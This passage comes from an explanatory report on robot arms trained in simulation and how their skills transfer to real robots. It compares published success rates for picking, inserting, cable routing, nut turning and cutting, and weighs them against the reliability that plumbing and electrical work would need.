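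The choice of simulated demonstrations can matter more than their number. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with ten successful real runs per task. For each of 1,200 simulated demonstrations, they estimated whether giving it more weight would make the policy more likely to reproduce those successes. They then picked 600 that helped and did not duplicate one another.

| Training data | Fitting a peg into a hole | Average of three tasks |
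|---|---|---|
| 10 real runs | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 real runs and all 1,200 simulated demonstrations | 17.5% | 25.8% |
| 10 real runs and 600 random simulated demonstrations | 7.5% | 25.8% |
| 10 real runs and 600 selected simulated demonstrations | 82.5% | 85.8% |

Each single-task figure comes from 40 real trials. The gain on the peg is far too large to be chance, and it suggests that a poor exchange rate sometimes reflects a few harmful demonstrations in the mix. However, the ten real runs came from a policy that had already learned the task in simulation, so they may have resembled some of the simulated demonstrations more closely than a person's movements would. Zhu and colleagues did not test selection with teleoperated demonstrations on the real robot.

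The training method also affects the rate. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained a drawer-opening policy with reinforcement learning in the simulator as well as imitation. With far fewer real demonstrations, this policy matched or beat policies trained only to imitate a mixture of real and simulated data.

### The real recordings these experiments start from

Almost all of these experiments used objects on a table or counter in a laboratory, and Maddukuri and colleagues leave high-precision insertion and long tasks to future work. The 10 to 40 trials behind each result are enough to detect a jump from 10% to 70%, but not the difference between 95% and 99%, which would matter to a plumber's customers. Some of the experiments also don't measure an exchange rate between simulated and real demonstrations. *DreamFAR* (2026) reports that adding 75 simulated demonstrations to 75 real ones nearly doubled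 a policy's score on putting bags of chips in a basket, to 63%. The researchers did not test 150 real demonstrations, so the gain might come just from having twice as much data.

More importantly for the trades, the co-training experiments began with successful real demonstrations of the same task, usually on the same robot and in the same place. Nobody has recorded such demonstrations for most plumbing and electrical jobs. The amount needed could still be manageable. If plumbing consists of 1,000 distinct operations and each needs 50 real demonstrations of 90 seconds, the total is 1,250 hours, about a third of the size of ABC-130K.

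If every operation needed fresh recordings in 20 kinds of building, the total would be 25,000 hours. The RoboSimGS results suggest that simulation could supply much of the variation in lighting and clutter. This evidence doesn't extend to corrosion, seized threads and pipes that bend, because those change the forces and none of these experiments varied anything like them.

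## General-purpose robot arms trained only in simulation

Co-training needs some real demonstrations of each task. Several teams have instead tried to train robot arms entirely in simulation, the way Figure and Skild train walking. Some of these arms can now pick up and move everyday objects in rooms that did not appear in their training.

Results like these can support the claim that a model trained in simulation works on a real robot without further training (zero-shot transfer), or the quite different claim that simulated data gives a model a better start before it trains on real demonstrations, which someone still has to collect. A robot that does well by either measure may still fail too often for anyone to pay for its work.

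### Moving objects with no real robot data

*MolmoB0T* (Deshpande, Guru et al., 2026) describes a vision-language-action model, MolmoBot, trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. For each demonstration, software at the Allen Institute for AI chose one of about 94,000 computer-generated interiors, added objects, and varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. A scripted planner then carried out the task, trying again if it dropped something. The software added small random errors to the planner's commands so that the training data would include imperfect movements. The interiors don't copy real places, so the data is synthetic but doesn't come from digital twins.

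The dataset contains 5,704 hours of robot experience, more than the 3,553 hours in ABC-130K, and is mostly picking things up and putting them down. Generating it took about 6,500 processor-hours. At cloud rental prices, the researchers estimate a cost of $2 to $5 per hour of robot data, which comes to $11,000 to $29,000 for the whole set, not counting the work of writing the software. Each processor produced data about 2.6 times as fast as a human operator would, assuming the operator loses two-thirds of the time to mistakes and resetting the scene.

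The team then tested the policy on a real arm in four rooms at two institutions. Each room had ten tasks, such as putting a roll of tape in a wooden box, and the team ran each policy three times on every task. The main comparison was with π0.5, which Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then on DROID, a dataset recorded with the same arm set-up. The team also trained a model with the architecture of the older π0 on their simulated data, to separate the effect of the data from that of the model's design.

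| Room | MolmoBot | π0 architecture, simulated data | π0.5, real data | π0, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Workroom | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Bedroom | 26 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Office | 21 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| All rooms | 79.2% | 46.7% | 39.2% | 9.2% |

With the same architecture, training on simulated data produced five times as many successes as training on the real data behind π0, which is strong evidence that the simulated data is useful. But it brought the π0 architecture only to about the level of π0.5, since their difference of nine successes in 120 trials could be chance. The rest of MolmoBot's lead comes from its own newer model, which uses a different vision-language model and also receives an image from half a second earlier.

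Camera position explains some of the gap too. Most DROID recordings show the scene from beside one of the robot's shoulders, whereas the simulated cameras could be anywhere around the table. In the kitchen, where the real camera was in the usual shoulder position, MolmoBot beat π0.5 by only two trials in 30. Varying the camera position is easy in a simulator, so this is an advantage of synthetic data. It would matter less to a company that builds its own robot and always mounts the camera in the same place.

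### More demonstrations, more objects, more rooms

Deshpande and colleagues tested which part of the data mattered by training separate policies only to pick up objects and giving each 30 real trials. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000, with the same interiors, improved results both in simulation and on the real arm. Adding more categories of object helped in simulation, but on the real arm the benefit soon levelled off. Adding more interiors with the same number of demonstrations had little effect in either setting.

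The researchers suggest that variety in shapes and movements matters more than variety in backgrounds, perhaps because the underlying vision model can already cope with unfamiliar rooms. They also note that each interior has several rooms, so even their smallest set may have been varied enough. Apple's simulated humanoid similarly improved little when the number of rooms rose from 100 to 1,000. By contrast, *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Robot VLAs with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) reports that more varied scenes directly improved zero-shot generalisation.

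MolmoBot can output either the absolute position of each joint or the change from its current position. The two versions performed about equally well in simulation, but the version that outputs absolute positions worked much better on the real arm.

The team also trained a version only to open doors, using 79,000 simulated door openings, and tested it on a wheeled robot with two arms. It opened 77.7% of doors in simulation. On three real doors that the robot had to pull open, with three trials each, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults occurred in five of the nine trials, so the test is weak evidence about the policy itself. The grasping results are still informative, because the robot grasped the handle in all three trials on one door but in only one of six on the other two, which had their handles on the right, a position that was rare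 in the training data.

### Simulated data as a starting point

Large robot models are usually *pre-trained* on a broad mixture of tasks, then *fine-tuned* for a particular one. *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated data could replace real data in pre-training.

Their dataset holds 7,433 hours of simulated work by four types of robot, in 70 tasks and 227 rooms. The robots handle rigid and hinged objects, cloth and liquids. People assemble each task from scripted skills such as picking, pouring and folding, and a planner works out the movements. Eight consumer graphics cards produce about 210 hours of data a day, so the full set would take about five weeks. Each episode costs less than $0.003, which puts all 637,498 episodes at less than $2,000, or about 26 cents per robot hour. That is roughly a tenth of MolmoBot's figure, although the two teams used different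 hardware and may have counted costs differently.

The researchers pre-trained a model with π0's architecture entirely on this data. They then fine-tuned this model and the official π0, which Physical Intelligence had pre-trained on its own real recordings, on the same tasks. They first compared the two on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks. Its scenes are tidy in the easy version and cluttered in the hard one.

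| Pre-training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No robot data | 23.5% | 2.5% |
| Physical Intelligence's real data | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| InternData-A1 | 60.0% | 26.5% |

On five everyday tasks with real robots, such as sweeping up paper balls and heating a sandwich, the model pre-trained in simulation did better than the one pre-trained on a company's real data by an average of 6.2 percentage points. That is about nine trials out of 150, which could be chance. The two models performed about equally well on four harder tasks: folding clothes, sorting small nuts and screws, unscrewing a bottle cap and zipping a bag. These results support the claim that simulated data can give a model as good a start as one company's real data, but they don't show that the robot could unscrew a cap without further training.

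Physical Intelligence has not released its dataset, so nobody outside the company can check how much it overlaps with the test tasks. InternData-A1 does overlap with them, since it contains more than 13,000 simulated demonstrations of sorting rubbish, one of the five everyday tasks. This overlap helps explain the result and is a reason to simulate a task before collecting any real data for it.

### Not all simulated data transfers

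Tian and colleagues also pre-trained models on three open datasets and compared them. RoboCasa is another simulated dataset, set in kitchens, while Open X-Embodiment and AgiBot World consist of real recordings.

| Pre-training data | Source | RoboTwin, easy | Sorting rubbish, real robot | Passing a bottle, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Real | 32.5% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| AgiBot World | Real | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
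| RoboCasa | Simulated | 50.0% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| InternData-A1 | Simulated | 60.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

RoboCasa was only ten points behind InternData-A1 in the simulated tests but far behind on real robots. The InternData-A1 paper attributes the difference to its dataset's more realistic images and larger size. InternData-A1 has about eight times as many demonstrations as the version of RoboCasa the paper lists, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. A simulated dataset that performs nearly as well as another in simulation can be much less useful on a real robot.

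Variety of movement seems to be an important part of data quality. When Tian and colleagues removed the plain pick-and-place tasks, which make up 31% of the data, the score on the hard benchmark fell from 25.0% to 22.5%. Removing the tasks with doors, lids and drawers, which make up only 12%, lowered it to 19.5%. This fits MolmoBot's results on variety. For the trades, it suggests that adding simulated turning, prying and pulling movements would help more than adding another million pick-ups.

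### How many simulated episodes equal a real one

The researchers also measured how many simulated episodes it takes to match the benefit of real ones. They fine-tuned copies of the model pre-trained on InternData-A1 on either 200 real episodes of a task or between 200 and 1,600 simulated ones, then tested each copy in 30 trials on a real robot.

For sorting rubbish and wiping up a stain, 200 simulated episodes worked about as well as 200 real ones, a ratio of 1:1. Flipping a package on a moving conveyor and picking out the object named in an instruction each took about 1,600 simulated episodes to match 200 real ones, a ratio of 8:1. This range is similar to the ratios of 2:1 and about 10:1 in the co-training experiments.

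Simulated episodes are so much cheaper than real ones that using eight to replace one is still attractive. At $0.003 each, 1,600 simulated episodes cost less than $5. Recording 200 real ones at a minute and a half each would take an operator five hours, not counting the time to reset the scene. But the 8:1 ratio applies to extra episodes for a model that had already practised these kinds of tasks in simulation. A model trained from scratch might need a different ratio.

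Training for six further tasks used 500 simulated episodes per task and no real ones. The real robots succeeded 87% of the time at closing a microwave, 63% at closing a box, and 50% to 60% at sweeping, handing an object from one arm to the other, making a sandwich and packing a box. The simulated scenes did not have to match the real ones closely in lighting, texture or layout, as long as the camera views and the robot's joint movements matched, so tasks like these do not seem to need an exact digital twin of the room.

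### Longer tasks

Model design can matter as much as the data. The model in *Sim2Real VLA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has two parts. One hides everything except the relevant objects and predicts the gripper's next key position, and the other moves the arm there. The robot then uses a separate check to determine whether the arm has arrived, and repeats the step if it hasn't.

The researchers fine-tuned several well-known models on the same simulated data and tested them all on six real tasks, with 20 trials each. Their own model succeeded in 73 of 120 trials (60.8%), and the best of the others in 33 (27.5%). The longer tasks were harder. The robot poured water with one arm in 17 of 20 trials, but it lifted a pan's lid, put a carrot inside and replaced the lid in only seven. Changing the background, the table or the objects barely affected the results.

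The policy never trained on real recordings, but the researchers used a small number of teleoperated runs and videos of people to set up the simulated scenes and seed the movements. For a plumbing task, someone would still have to film the job. When the researchers added real demonstrations after the simulated training, success on a table-setting task fell from 85% to 60% with five demonstrations and rose to 90% with ten. The researchers think five were enough to disturb what the model had learned in simulation but too few to replace it.

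A *world-action model* predicts what the robot's cameras will see next together with the robot's next movements. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks. On a real arm, it lifted a banana and a brick in five of ten trials each, and opened a drawer and put a strawberry in a bowl in two of ten each, averaging 35%. A different type of policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task averaged 25%. The researchers say this isn't a controlled comparison, and the gap is only four trials in 40. The simulated demonstrations were inexpensive, but training took 40 data-centre processors about three days.

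Wang and colleagues describe this early result as the first of its kind, to their knowledge. Two months earlier, however, *DexWorldModel* (2026) had reported running another world model, trained only in simulation, on a real two-armed robot. For comparison with real data, it lists success rates of 35%, 20%, 15% and 5% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 after fine-tuning on 50 real demonstrations per task. Zhao and colleagues report the same four rates on the same tasks for GR00T N1.5 fine-tuned on simulated data. One of the two descriptions is probably wrong, so the comparison can't show that training in simulation beats fine-tuning on 50 real demonstrations per task.

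### Rooms the robot has never entered

Tests in unfamiliar rooms are especially relevant to the trades. Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, trained a two-armed wheeled robot on kitchen tasks such as carrying a mug to the sink, putting a bowl in a drawer and pouring from a bottle. They used 2,778 hours of scripted simulation and 460 hours of the model's own attempts in other simulated buildings. They also trained the model on about a million questions about the simulated scenes, such as how far away the mug is.

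The comparison model, π0.5, was fine-tuned on up to 200 real demonstrations per task, all from one mock kitchen. The table counts only trials in which the robot completed the whole task.

| Test location | SimVLA, no real demonstrations | π0.5 with 200 real demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, as recorded | 38 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Mock kitchen, objects and furniture moved | 41 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
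| Mock kitchen, new lighting and background | 35 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Pantry | 26 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Real home | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The policy trained on real demonstrations did better than the simulation-trained policy in the kitchen where the researchers recorded them, but it was almost useless elsewhere. The simulation-trained policy performed about equally well everywhere. This is the best evidence so far that simulation could save recording time for work in unfamiliar buildings. A fairer comparison would have used 200 real demonstrations spread over many homes, and the policy trained on them would probably have done better in new places. However, collecting those demonstrations would mean taking the robot to every home.

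Without the policy's own attempts in its training data, SimVLA completed 14 of 100 trials in the mock kitchen instead of 38. Those attempts supplied examples of recovering from small errors, such as stopping slightly too far from the counter.

A small amount of real measurement was also necessary. Baik and Lee recorded the real arms' movements and adjusted the simulated robot to match them, which cut the average error in the gripper's position from 83 to 13 mm. This step, called system identification, has to happen once per robot and doesn't need repeating for every sink.

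SimVLA criticises MolmoBot for testing mobile work on a real robot with only one task, opening doors. In the paper's simulated tests, MolmoBot never succeeded when the target object started out of view. The SimVLA model often did, because its training included searching for objects. A nut at the back of a cabinet is usually out of view at first, so a plumbing robot would also need to be able to search.

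### Reliability for paid work

Whether a success rate is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a successful action saves a worker s seconds and a failed one costs c seconds to put right. The robot breaks even when its success rate is

p = c / (c + s)

If a robot arm saves 30 seconds each time it hands over a tool and wastes two minutes each time it drops one, it must succeed 80% of the time to break even, almost exactly the rate MolmoBot achieved with objects on a table. If the arm saves the same 30 seconds by making a joint, but a bad joint floods the cabinet and wastes a day's work, it must succeed 99.9% of the time. Simulation-trained arms may therefore be close to useful for fetching and holding things, but they are nowhere near reliable enough to make the joint.

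None of these tests could have demonstrated a 99.9% success rate. A policy that never failed in 120 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 2.5%, and showing a 99% success rate with reasonable confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. Each trial also covered only one short task, usually with a researcher standing by.

No policy trained only in simulation had to push a tight-fitting part into place or tighten a nut in any of these experiments. Deshpande and colleagues used only rigid and hinged objects because they were limited to tasks that a simulator models accurately. They name contact-rich work and soft objects as the next difficulties. Baik and Lee list soft objects and fine handwork as future work. Tian and colleagues simulated cloth and liquids, but they say that highly dexterous tasks, such as tying shoelaces or threading a needle, are still hard to simulate.

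Deshpande and colleagues don't expect simulation to replace all real recording. They say reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work, including the robot's failures and a person's corrections. They hope cheap simulated practice will cover the easy interactions, so that people can spend their recording time on tasks that scripts can't perform or simulators can't model.

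## Experiments on inserting, tightening and cutting

The simulation-trained arms described so far mostly moved objects from one place to another. Plumbers and electricians also push plugs into sockets, turn nuts and cut pipe, and success in these jobs depends on the forces between the parts. Goldberg included such jobs among the tasks for which simulation doesn't seem to work. Several laboratories have since transferred closely related skills from simulation to real robots, including snapping electrical terminals onto a rail and threading cables through clips, but tightening and cutting have proved harder.

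### Why contact is hard to simulate

Small errors in a simulated part matter more when the fit is tight. A peg that is narrower than its hole by a clearance c and has entered to a depth d can tilt by only about c/d radians before it touches both sides. At a depth of 20 mm, a clearance of 1.4 mm allows a tilt of about 4 degrees, and a clearance of 0.02 mm allows about 0.06 degrees. If the simulator makes the tighter hole 0.1 mm too wide, the simulated peg has six times the real clearance, and the policy can learn an imprecise push that jams the real peg.

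Where friction is involved, small errors can change the outcome. Two surfaces stick together until the sideways force on them exceeds μN, where N is the force pressing them together and μ is the friction coefficient, and then they slip. In *Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to place steel reinforcing bars with a mass of about 0.7 kg and so a weight of about 6.9 newtons. To hold such a bar by friction alone, each of two gripper pads has to press with at least 6.9/(2μ) newtons. That is 2.9 newtons if μ is 1.2 and 11.4 newtons if μ is 0.3, and the team varied the pads' friction across that whole range. A policy that always pressed each pad with 5 newtons would hold the bar in some of these simulations and drop it in others.

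Many parts also bend, and most robot simulators treat parts as rigid. Lämmle, Bálint and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills*, had to add the missing force themselves. Electricians mount terminals in control cabinets by pressing them onto a metal strip called a DIN rail, and a plastic hook on the terminal bends aside and then snaps back. The simplest formula for a springy hook is

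F = 3EIy / L³

Here F is the force that bends the hook by a distance y, L is the hook's length, E is the stiffness of the plastic, and I depends on the hook's cross-section and increases with the cube of its thickness. A hook 10% thicker than the simulated one therefore takes about 33% more force to bend the same distance.

Cables are harder to simulate because they can take on any number of shapes. A common shortcut is to model a cable as a chain. *CableVLA* (2026), for example, models a 9 mm cable as 77 rigid pieces joined by springs. Dividing the cable into a fine mesh and computing how each part stretches and compresses is more accurate but slower. Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues (2026) offer both models in *WireCraft* but have not calibrated either against a real wire.

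Cutting changes the number of objects in the scene as well as their shapes. *DexNinja*, which taught a robot to slice fruit, found no simulator that could handle both cutting deformable objects and a complete robot, so it ran two and passed the forces on the knife from one to the other.

Touch is hard to simulate for a related reason. The DexNinja software estimates pressure from how far the food sinks into the simulated fingertip, and sideways force from how fast the two slide past each other. The researchers then have to fit these estimates to the real sensor's readings. Hard parts such as a brass nut barely sink in, so the depth depends largely on how the engineers configured the simulator.

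### Assembly without real demonstrations

In 2023, NVIDIA researchers and their collaborators showed with IndustReal that robots could learn assembly in simulation and then perform it on real parts. AutoMate later extended the approach to more part shapes. Lämmle and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues, who built IndustReal, achieved success rates of 76.7% for pegs, 92.5% for gears and 85.0% for connectors. IndustReal and AutoMate both needed a computer model of each part and an accurate estimate of its position, which factories usually have but a plumber opening a cabinet does not.

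These assumptions also fail for rebar, because almost no bent bar matches its drawing exactly. Sun and colleagues had a robot lower a rectangular loop of rebar into three slots of a rack with 1.4 mm of clearance. They generated nine designs in simulation, each with 20 variants that had lengths up to 5% off, corners up to 3 degrees off and branches twisted by up to 5 degrees.

A robot that has to find three slots by chance would rarely earn its first reward, which is also why the simulated hand failed to learn to hammer. Sun and colleagues therefore started half of the practice attempts with the bar already partly in place. To find these starting positions, they took a finished assembly, pushed the bar out with random forces and saved the positions it passed through.

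A "teacher" policy then learned through reinforcement learning, with the exact position of everything as input and a penalty for pressing harder than 30 newtons. A "student" policy learned to copy the teacher using only camera images and its joint positions. Half of the student's training came from its own attempts, with the teacher supplying the right movement at each step, so it also learned how to recover from its mistakes.

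The student policy, trained without real data, seated bars from a factory production run in 91.3% of 150 real attempts. Each attempt began with the bar in the gripper, and the rack was a standard part of known shape. Both bar designs in the real tests were among the nine used in training. In the researchers' comparisons, the policy trained on many designs outperformed one trained on a single design, even on that design.

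Training in simulation has also transferred to much tighter fits. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports a policy that was trained on a single simulated task, inserting a hexagonal part, and then succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight new insertion tasks in the real world. The smallest clearance in the real tests was 0.02 mm. The policy uses force feedback, which probably helps it handle new shapes, since feeling for an edge and easing a part in are useful whatever the part looks like.

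Lämmle and colleagues broke the job of mounting a terminal on a rail into movements that engineers had already programmed. The robot moves down until it touches the rail, slides until a fixed hook catches, then tilts the terminal until the flexible hook snaps into place. The team used reinforcement learning to choose the settings for these movements, and the robot could try up to six movements in a row. On a real arm, the policies succeeded in 100% of attempts in the best case without further tuning, even when the terminal started out of position. However, the robot started with the terminal in its grip, and the researchers had adjusted the simulator by hand to match measurements from real assemblies. Still, electricians do this job, and simulated practice suits it well because most snap-hooks are hard to take apart again.

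### Cables and plugs

In *SILO*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to pull a cable through U-shaped clips without demonstrations. Their simulated cable is a chain of rigid links with springs at the joints. After every step, the software shifts each spring's resting position slightly towards the current bend, so the cable stays a little bent, as a real one does. The spring settings don't correspond to measured properties of any material, but the model is fast enough to simulate thousands of cables at once.

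The policy was trained only on the difficult part, getting a cable through one clip while holding the cable's end. Ordinary motion planning picked up the cable and moved it from clip to clip. With a real nylon rope, the robot succeeded in 24 of 24 attempts with one clip, 22 of 24 with two and 18 of 24 with three. An earlier system that learned from thousands of real demonstrations had succeeded 19, 14 and 12 times. The new robot took 87 seconds for three clips, compared with about 200 for the earlier system. However, it was given the exact positions of the clips in advance, which an electrician in an old building wouldn't have.

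The real robot succeeded much more often after training in simulation from varied starting points. When the simulated cable always approached the clip from the same place, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts from difficult starting positions. When the simulated cable's starting point varied by up to 40 cm, the robot succeeded in 15. The same policy handled an Ethernet cable and a charger cable as well as it handled the rope, but with a thicker HDMI cable its success with three clips fell to 14 of 24.

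A digital twin also runs while the real robot works. The software sends each command to a simulated copy of the arm first, and the real arm then moves to the position the simulated one reached. This removes most of the difference between the simulated and real motors. The method succeeded in 15 of the 20 difficult attempts, compared with 10 for a conventional transfer with carefully matched motor settings and a penalty for collisions in training.

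Zhu and colleagues found that, in simulation, a policy with access to exact positions inserted a DisplayPort-style connector about 93% of the time, while one that relied on camera images succeeded about 3% of the time. Most of the difficulty in that simulator was therefore in seeing how the connector was turned. Early policies trained only in simulation did poorly on the real arm, so the researchers mixed simulated data with real demonstrations.

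| Task on the real arm | Real demonstrations only | Best mixture with simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet-style plug into a socket | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wire into a clip | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Wire into a straight channel | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Only the plug's gain is too large to be chance. Every policy brought the plug close to the socket in at least 80% of attempts, so reaching wasn't the problem. The simulated data mainly seems to have taught the robot to pick up the plug at an angle that would still fit the socket, which a simulator can teach without modelling the final push exactly. The wires' stiffness and the simulated contact forces remain unchecked, and the researchers did not use the real arm's force sensor.

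### Practising in a corrected twin

Another approach starts with real demonstrations and uses simulation for the practice that follows. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on a robot with human-like hands in *Real2Worlds2Real*. An AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra builds and corrects the digital twin.

For each task, the researchers trained a policy to imitate 60 real demonstrations. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a second, smaller program that adjusts the policy's movements. In one version the robot practised in the real world, and in another in the twin with the same amount of data. Each policy made 30 real attempts at each task.

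| Task | Imitation only | With real practice | With practice in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg into a hole | 20 | 26 | 30 |
| Gear onto a board | 13 | 26 | 28 |
| Pick up a bottle cap and screw it tight | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| Stack two cups | 16 | 29 | 30 |
| Pull out a tissue and wipe a table | 14 | 18 | 21 |

Practice in the twin worked at least as well as real practice on every task. The differences between twin and real practice are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the gains over imitation are large on every task except wiping. The researchers think the twin worked so well partly because it exposed the policy to more starting positions.

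The robot's success depended heavily on the quality of the twin. Gu and colleagues gave the same videos to SimFoundry, which builds twins from phone video, and it produced gears without teeth and with the wrong distance between their shafts. After practising in that twin, the robot fitted the gear in 12 of 30 attempts, about the same as with no practice. A twin can therefore look convincing and still be useless for training if it lacks the details the task depends on.

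The experiment closest to plumbing was turning a nut five full rotations on a fixed bolt. Imitation alone succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts. The agent, which combined a scripted turning motion with a policy that adjusted to what happened, succeeded in 22. Two other agent-based systems using the same simulated worlds succeeded in 16 and 19, so the agent's lead over the better one could be chance. The researchers attribute the lower scores to scripted movements that failed when the nut was in a slightly different place. They did not test how further real practice would compare on this task.

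A nut can also turn five times and still be too loose. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) trains a robot hand to fasten nuts and drive screws, and it uses a similar measure, the share of the required rotations that the hand completes. Neither measure shows whether a joint would be watertight.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the agent could carry out system identification from ordinary video. Across seven tests, its estimates of friction, bounciness and pendulum length were off by 4.2% on average, compared with 119.4% for the physics engine's default settings and 25.0% for handbook values suggested by a language model. Not every method could handle all seven tests, so these averages aren't strictly comparable. An error of 119.4% could turn a friction coefficient of 0.3 into 0.66, enough to change whether a part slips. The method needs visible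 motion, so a seized nut would still require a force measurement.

The agent can also turn one twin into many digital cousins. Gu and colleagues spread a fixed total of 1,000 simulated cup-stacking demonstrations over between 10 and 1,000 worlds. Performance in 100 new scenes rose steadily with the number of worlds. MolmoBot's developers, by contrast, gained little from extra rooms. The results may differ because the cousins vary the cups as well as the surroundings. When Gu and colleagues kept the worlds fixed and added demonstrations, the gains levelled off until the agent began adding corrections for the policy's failures.

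The agent needs fewer tokens to build new scenes as it saves procedures that worked. With a library of skills from related tasks, it used 13.9 million tokens to build a lemon-cutting scene, about half the 28.1 million it needed with only its basic skills.

### Simulating the approach and recording the contact

Training data for reaching towards a part needs a lot of variety but little physical accuracy. Data for the contact needs accurate forces, but the contact looks much the same wherever the part is. In *SARI*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated the approach and used a real robot to record only the contact. In their main test, the robot pressed a small button to switch on a lamp. The lamp could stand in any of six places on a table, and the real recordings covered only two.

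They compared four policies, all with the same starting model and the same amount of further training.

| Training data | Real recording time | Reached the lamp in the four new places | Switched it on, two recorded places | Switched it on, four new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 simulated full tasks | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 real full tasks | 28.0 minutes | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Both of the above | 28.0 minutes | 25% | 55% | 0% |
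| 180 simulated approaches and 60 real contacts | 18.4 minutes | 100% | 50% | 27.5% |

The policy trained only in simulation reached the lamp every time but never switched it on. Its simulator represented contact with a crude on-or-off rule, so better physics might have helped, but the result shows that a policy can learn one part of a task and fail completely at another. Training on a mix of full simulated and real tasks didn't solve the problem. That policy tended to go where the lamp had stood in the real recordings, even when the lamp was somewhere else.

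Splitting the task cut real recording time by 34%, so contact took up about two-thirds of the operator's time. That limits how much time simulating the approach motion can save on a single demonstration. The saving is larger when a robot has to work in many places. Recording 30 full demonstrations in each of the six positions would have taken about 84 minutes, compared with 18.4 minutes for the split method, although full recordings would probably have produced a higher success rate.

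The method also worked on four other household tasks, with varying success. In places with no real recordings, the robot opened a book in 81% of attempts, pressed a larger button on a lamp in 75%, pulled out a tissue in 44% and opened a drawer in 25%. Each figure except the lamp's comes from only 16 attempts. Even where the researchers had recorded the contact, the lamp and drawer policies succeeded only half the time, so 30 recordings in each place were not enough to teach the robot to press or pull reliably.

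For the two halves to fit together, the simulated and real data had to describe movements in the same way, so He and colleagues expressed each movement relative to the wrist camera. "Move 2 cm towards the button" then meant the same in both. Policies that instead output joint angles or speeds failed every trial. The researchers also had to match colours and fill holes in the simulated images by hand, and to choose where the approach ends and contact begins.

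### Cutting

Every real practice cut uses up material, so cutting is a good candidate for simulation. In the *DexNinja* experiments, one robot hand steadied a strawberry, apple, banana or potato while the other cut it in half with a knife. The researchers recorded five real demonstrations for each food and generated 50 simulated ones. Policies trained on only the simulated cuts succeeded in 34 of 100 real attempts, those trained on only the real cuts in 31, and those trained on both in 50.

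The researchers then added more simulated cuts while keeping the number of real ones fixed. Each simulated cut took ten minutes to compute, and each improvement required more computing time than the last.

| Simulated cuts | Successes in 100 real attempts | Extra computing for each additional success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | |
| 50 | 50 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 56 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 300 | 63 | 4 hours 46 minutes |

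The success rate rose by about 5.5 percentage points each time the number of simulated cuts doubled. If that trend continued, reaching 90% would take about 9,000 cuts, or 1,500 hours of computing. Using 100 processors would reduce that to 15 hours, so computing time would be only a minor obstacle.

The simulation's physics will probably be the first thing to limit improvement. The policy trained with 50 simulated cuts failed 50 times, and the researchers traced the causes. In 17 failures, the material didn't behave as it had in simulation. For instance, the blade stalled or squashed the fruit instead of going through it. Another 19 came from poor grasping or contact control, and the rest from misjudged positions, collisions and the limits of the arms. If more cuts of the same kind can't fix the 17 physics failures, success would level off at about 83%, however much computing power is used.

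The touch sensors mainly helped the robot avoid damaging the food. Without them, successful cuts fell from 50 to 43 in 100, while attempts that left the food undamaged fell from 60 to 45. A policy for cutting lemons succeeded in eight of ten attempts with one cut, seven with two and three with more. Success fell mostly because the robot had to reposition the lemon each time. An electrician stripping a cable has a similar problem, since the blade must cut the insulation without nicking the copper, and the job often takes several cuts.

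### Which trade operations have transferred

The table lists the best real-robot result for each operation that resembles trade work.

| Operation | Real demonstrations of the task | Conditions | Real success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion with clearances down to 0.02 mm | None | Eight different tasks | 95.0% | *InsertAnything* |
| Seating rebar in a rack | None | Bar already in the gripper, rack of known shape | 137 of 150 | Sun and colleagues |
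| Snapping a terminal onto a rail | None | Terminal already in the gripper, simulator tuned to real measurements | Up to 100% | Lämmle and colleagues |
| Cable through three clips | None | Clip positions known | 18 of 24 | Tao and colleagues |
| Ethernet-style plug into a socket | Yes, mixed with simulated ones | Socket fixed, plug within a 3 cm square | 16 of 20 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Fitting a gear | 60 | Practice in a digital twin | 28 of 30 | Gu and colleagues |
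| Screwing on a bottle cap | 60 | Practice in a digital twin | 28 of 30 | Gu and colleagues |
| Turning a nut five times | 60 | Bolt fixed in place | 22 of 30 | Gu and colleagues |
| Cutting soft food in half | 5 per food | 300 simulated cuts added | 63 of 100 | *DexNinja* |

Goldberg's doubt now looks too broad for an electrician's bench work. Skills learned in simulation transfer well to rigid parts with known shapes, sometimes with no real demonstrations, and even to flexible cables when the clip positions are known. The evidence is much weaker for jobs that depend on how hard to push or turn. All of these tests took place in laboratories, with clean parts, good light and researchers choosing what the robot faced.

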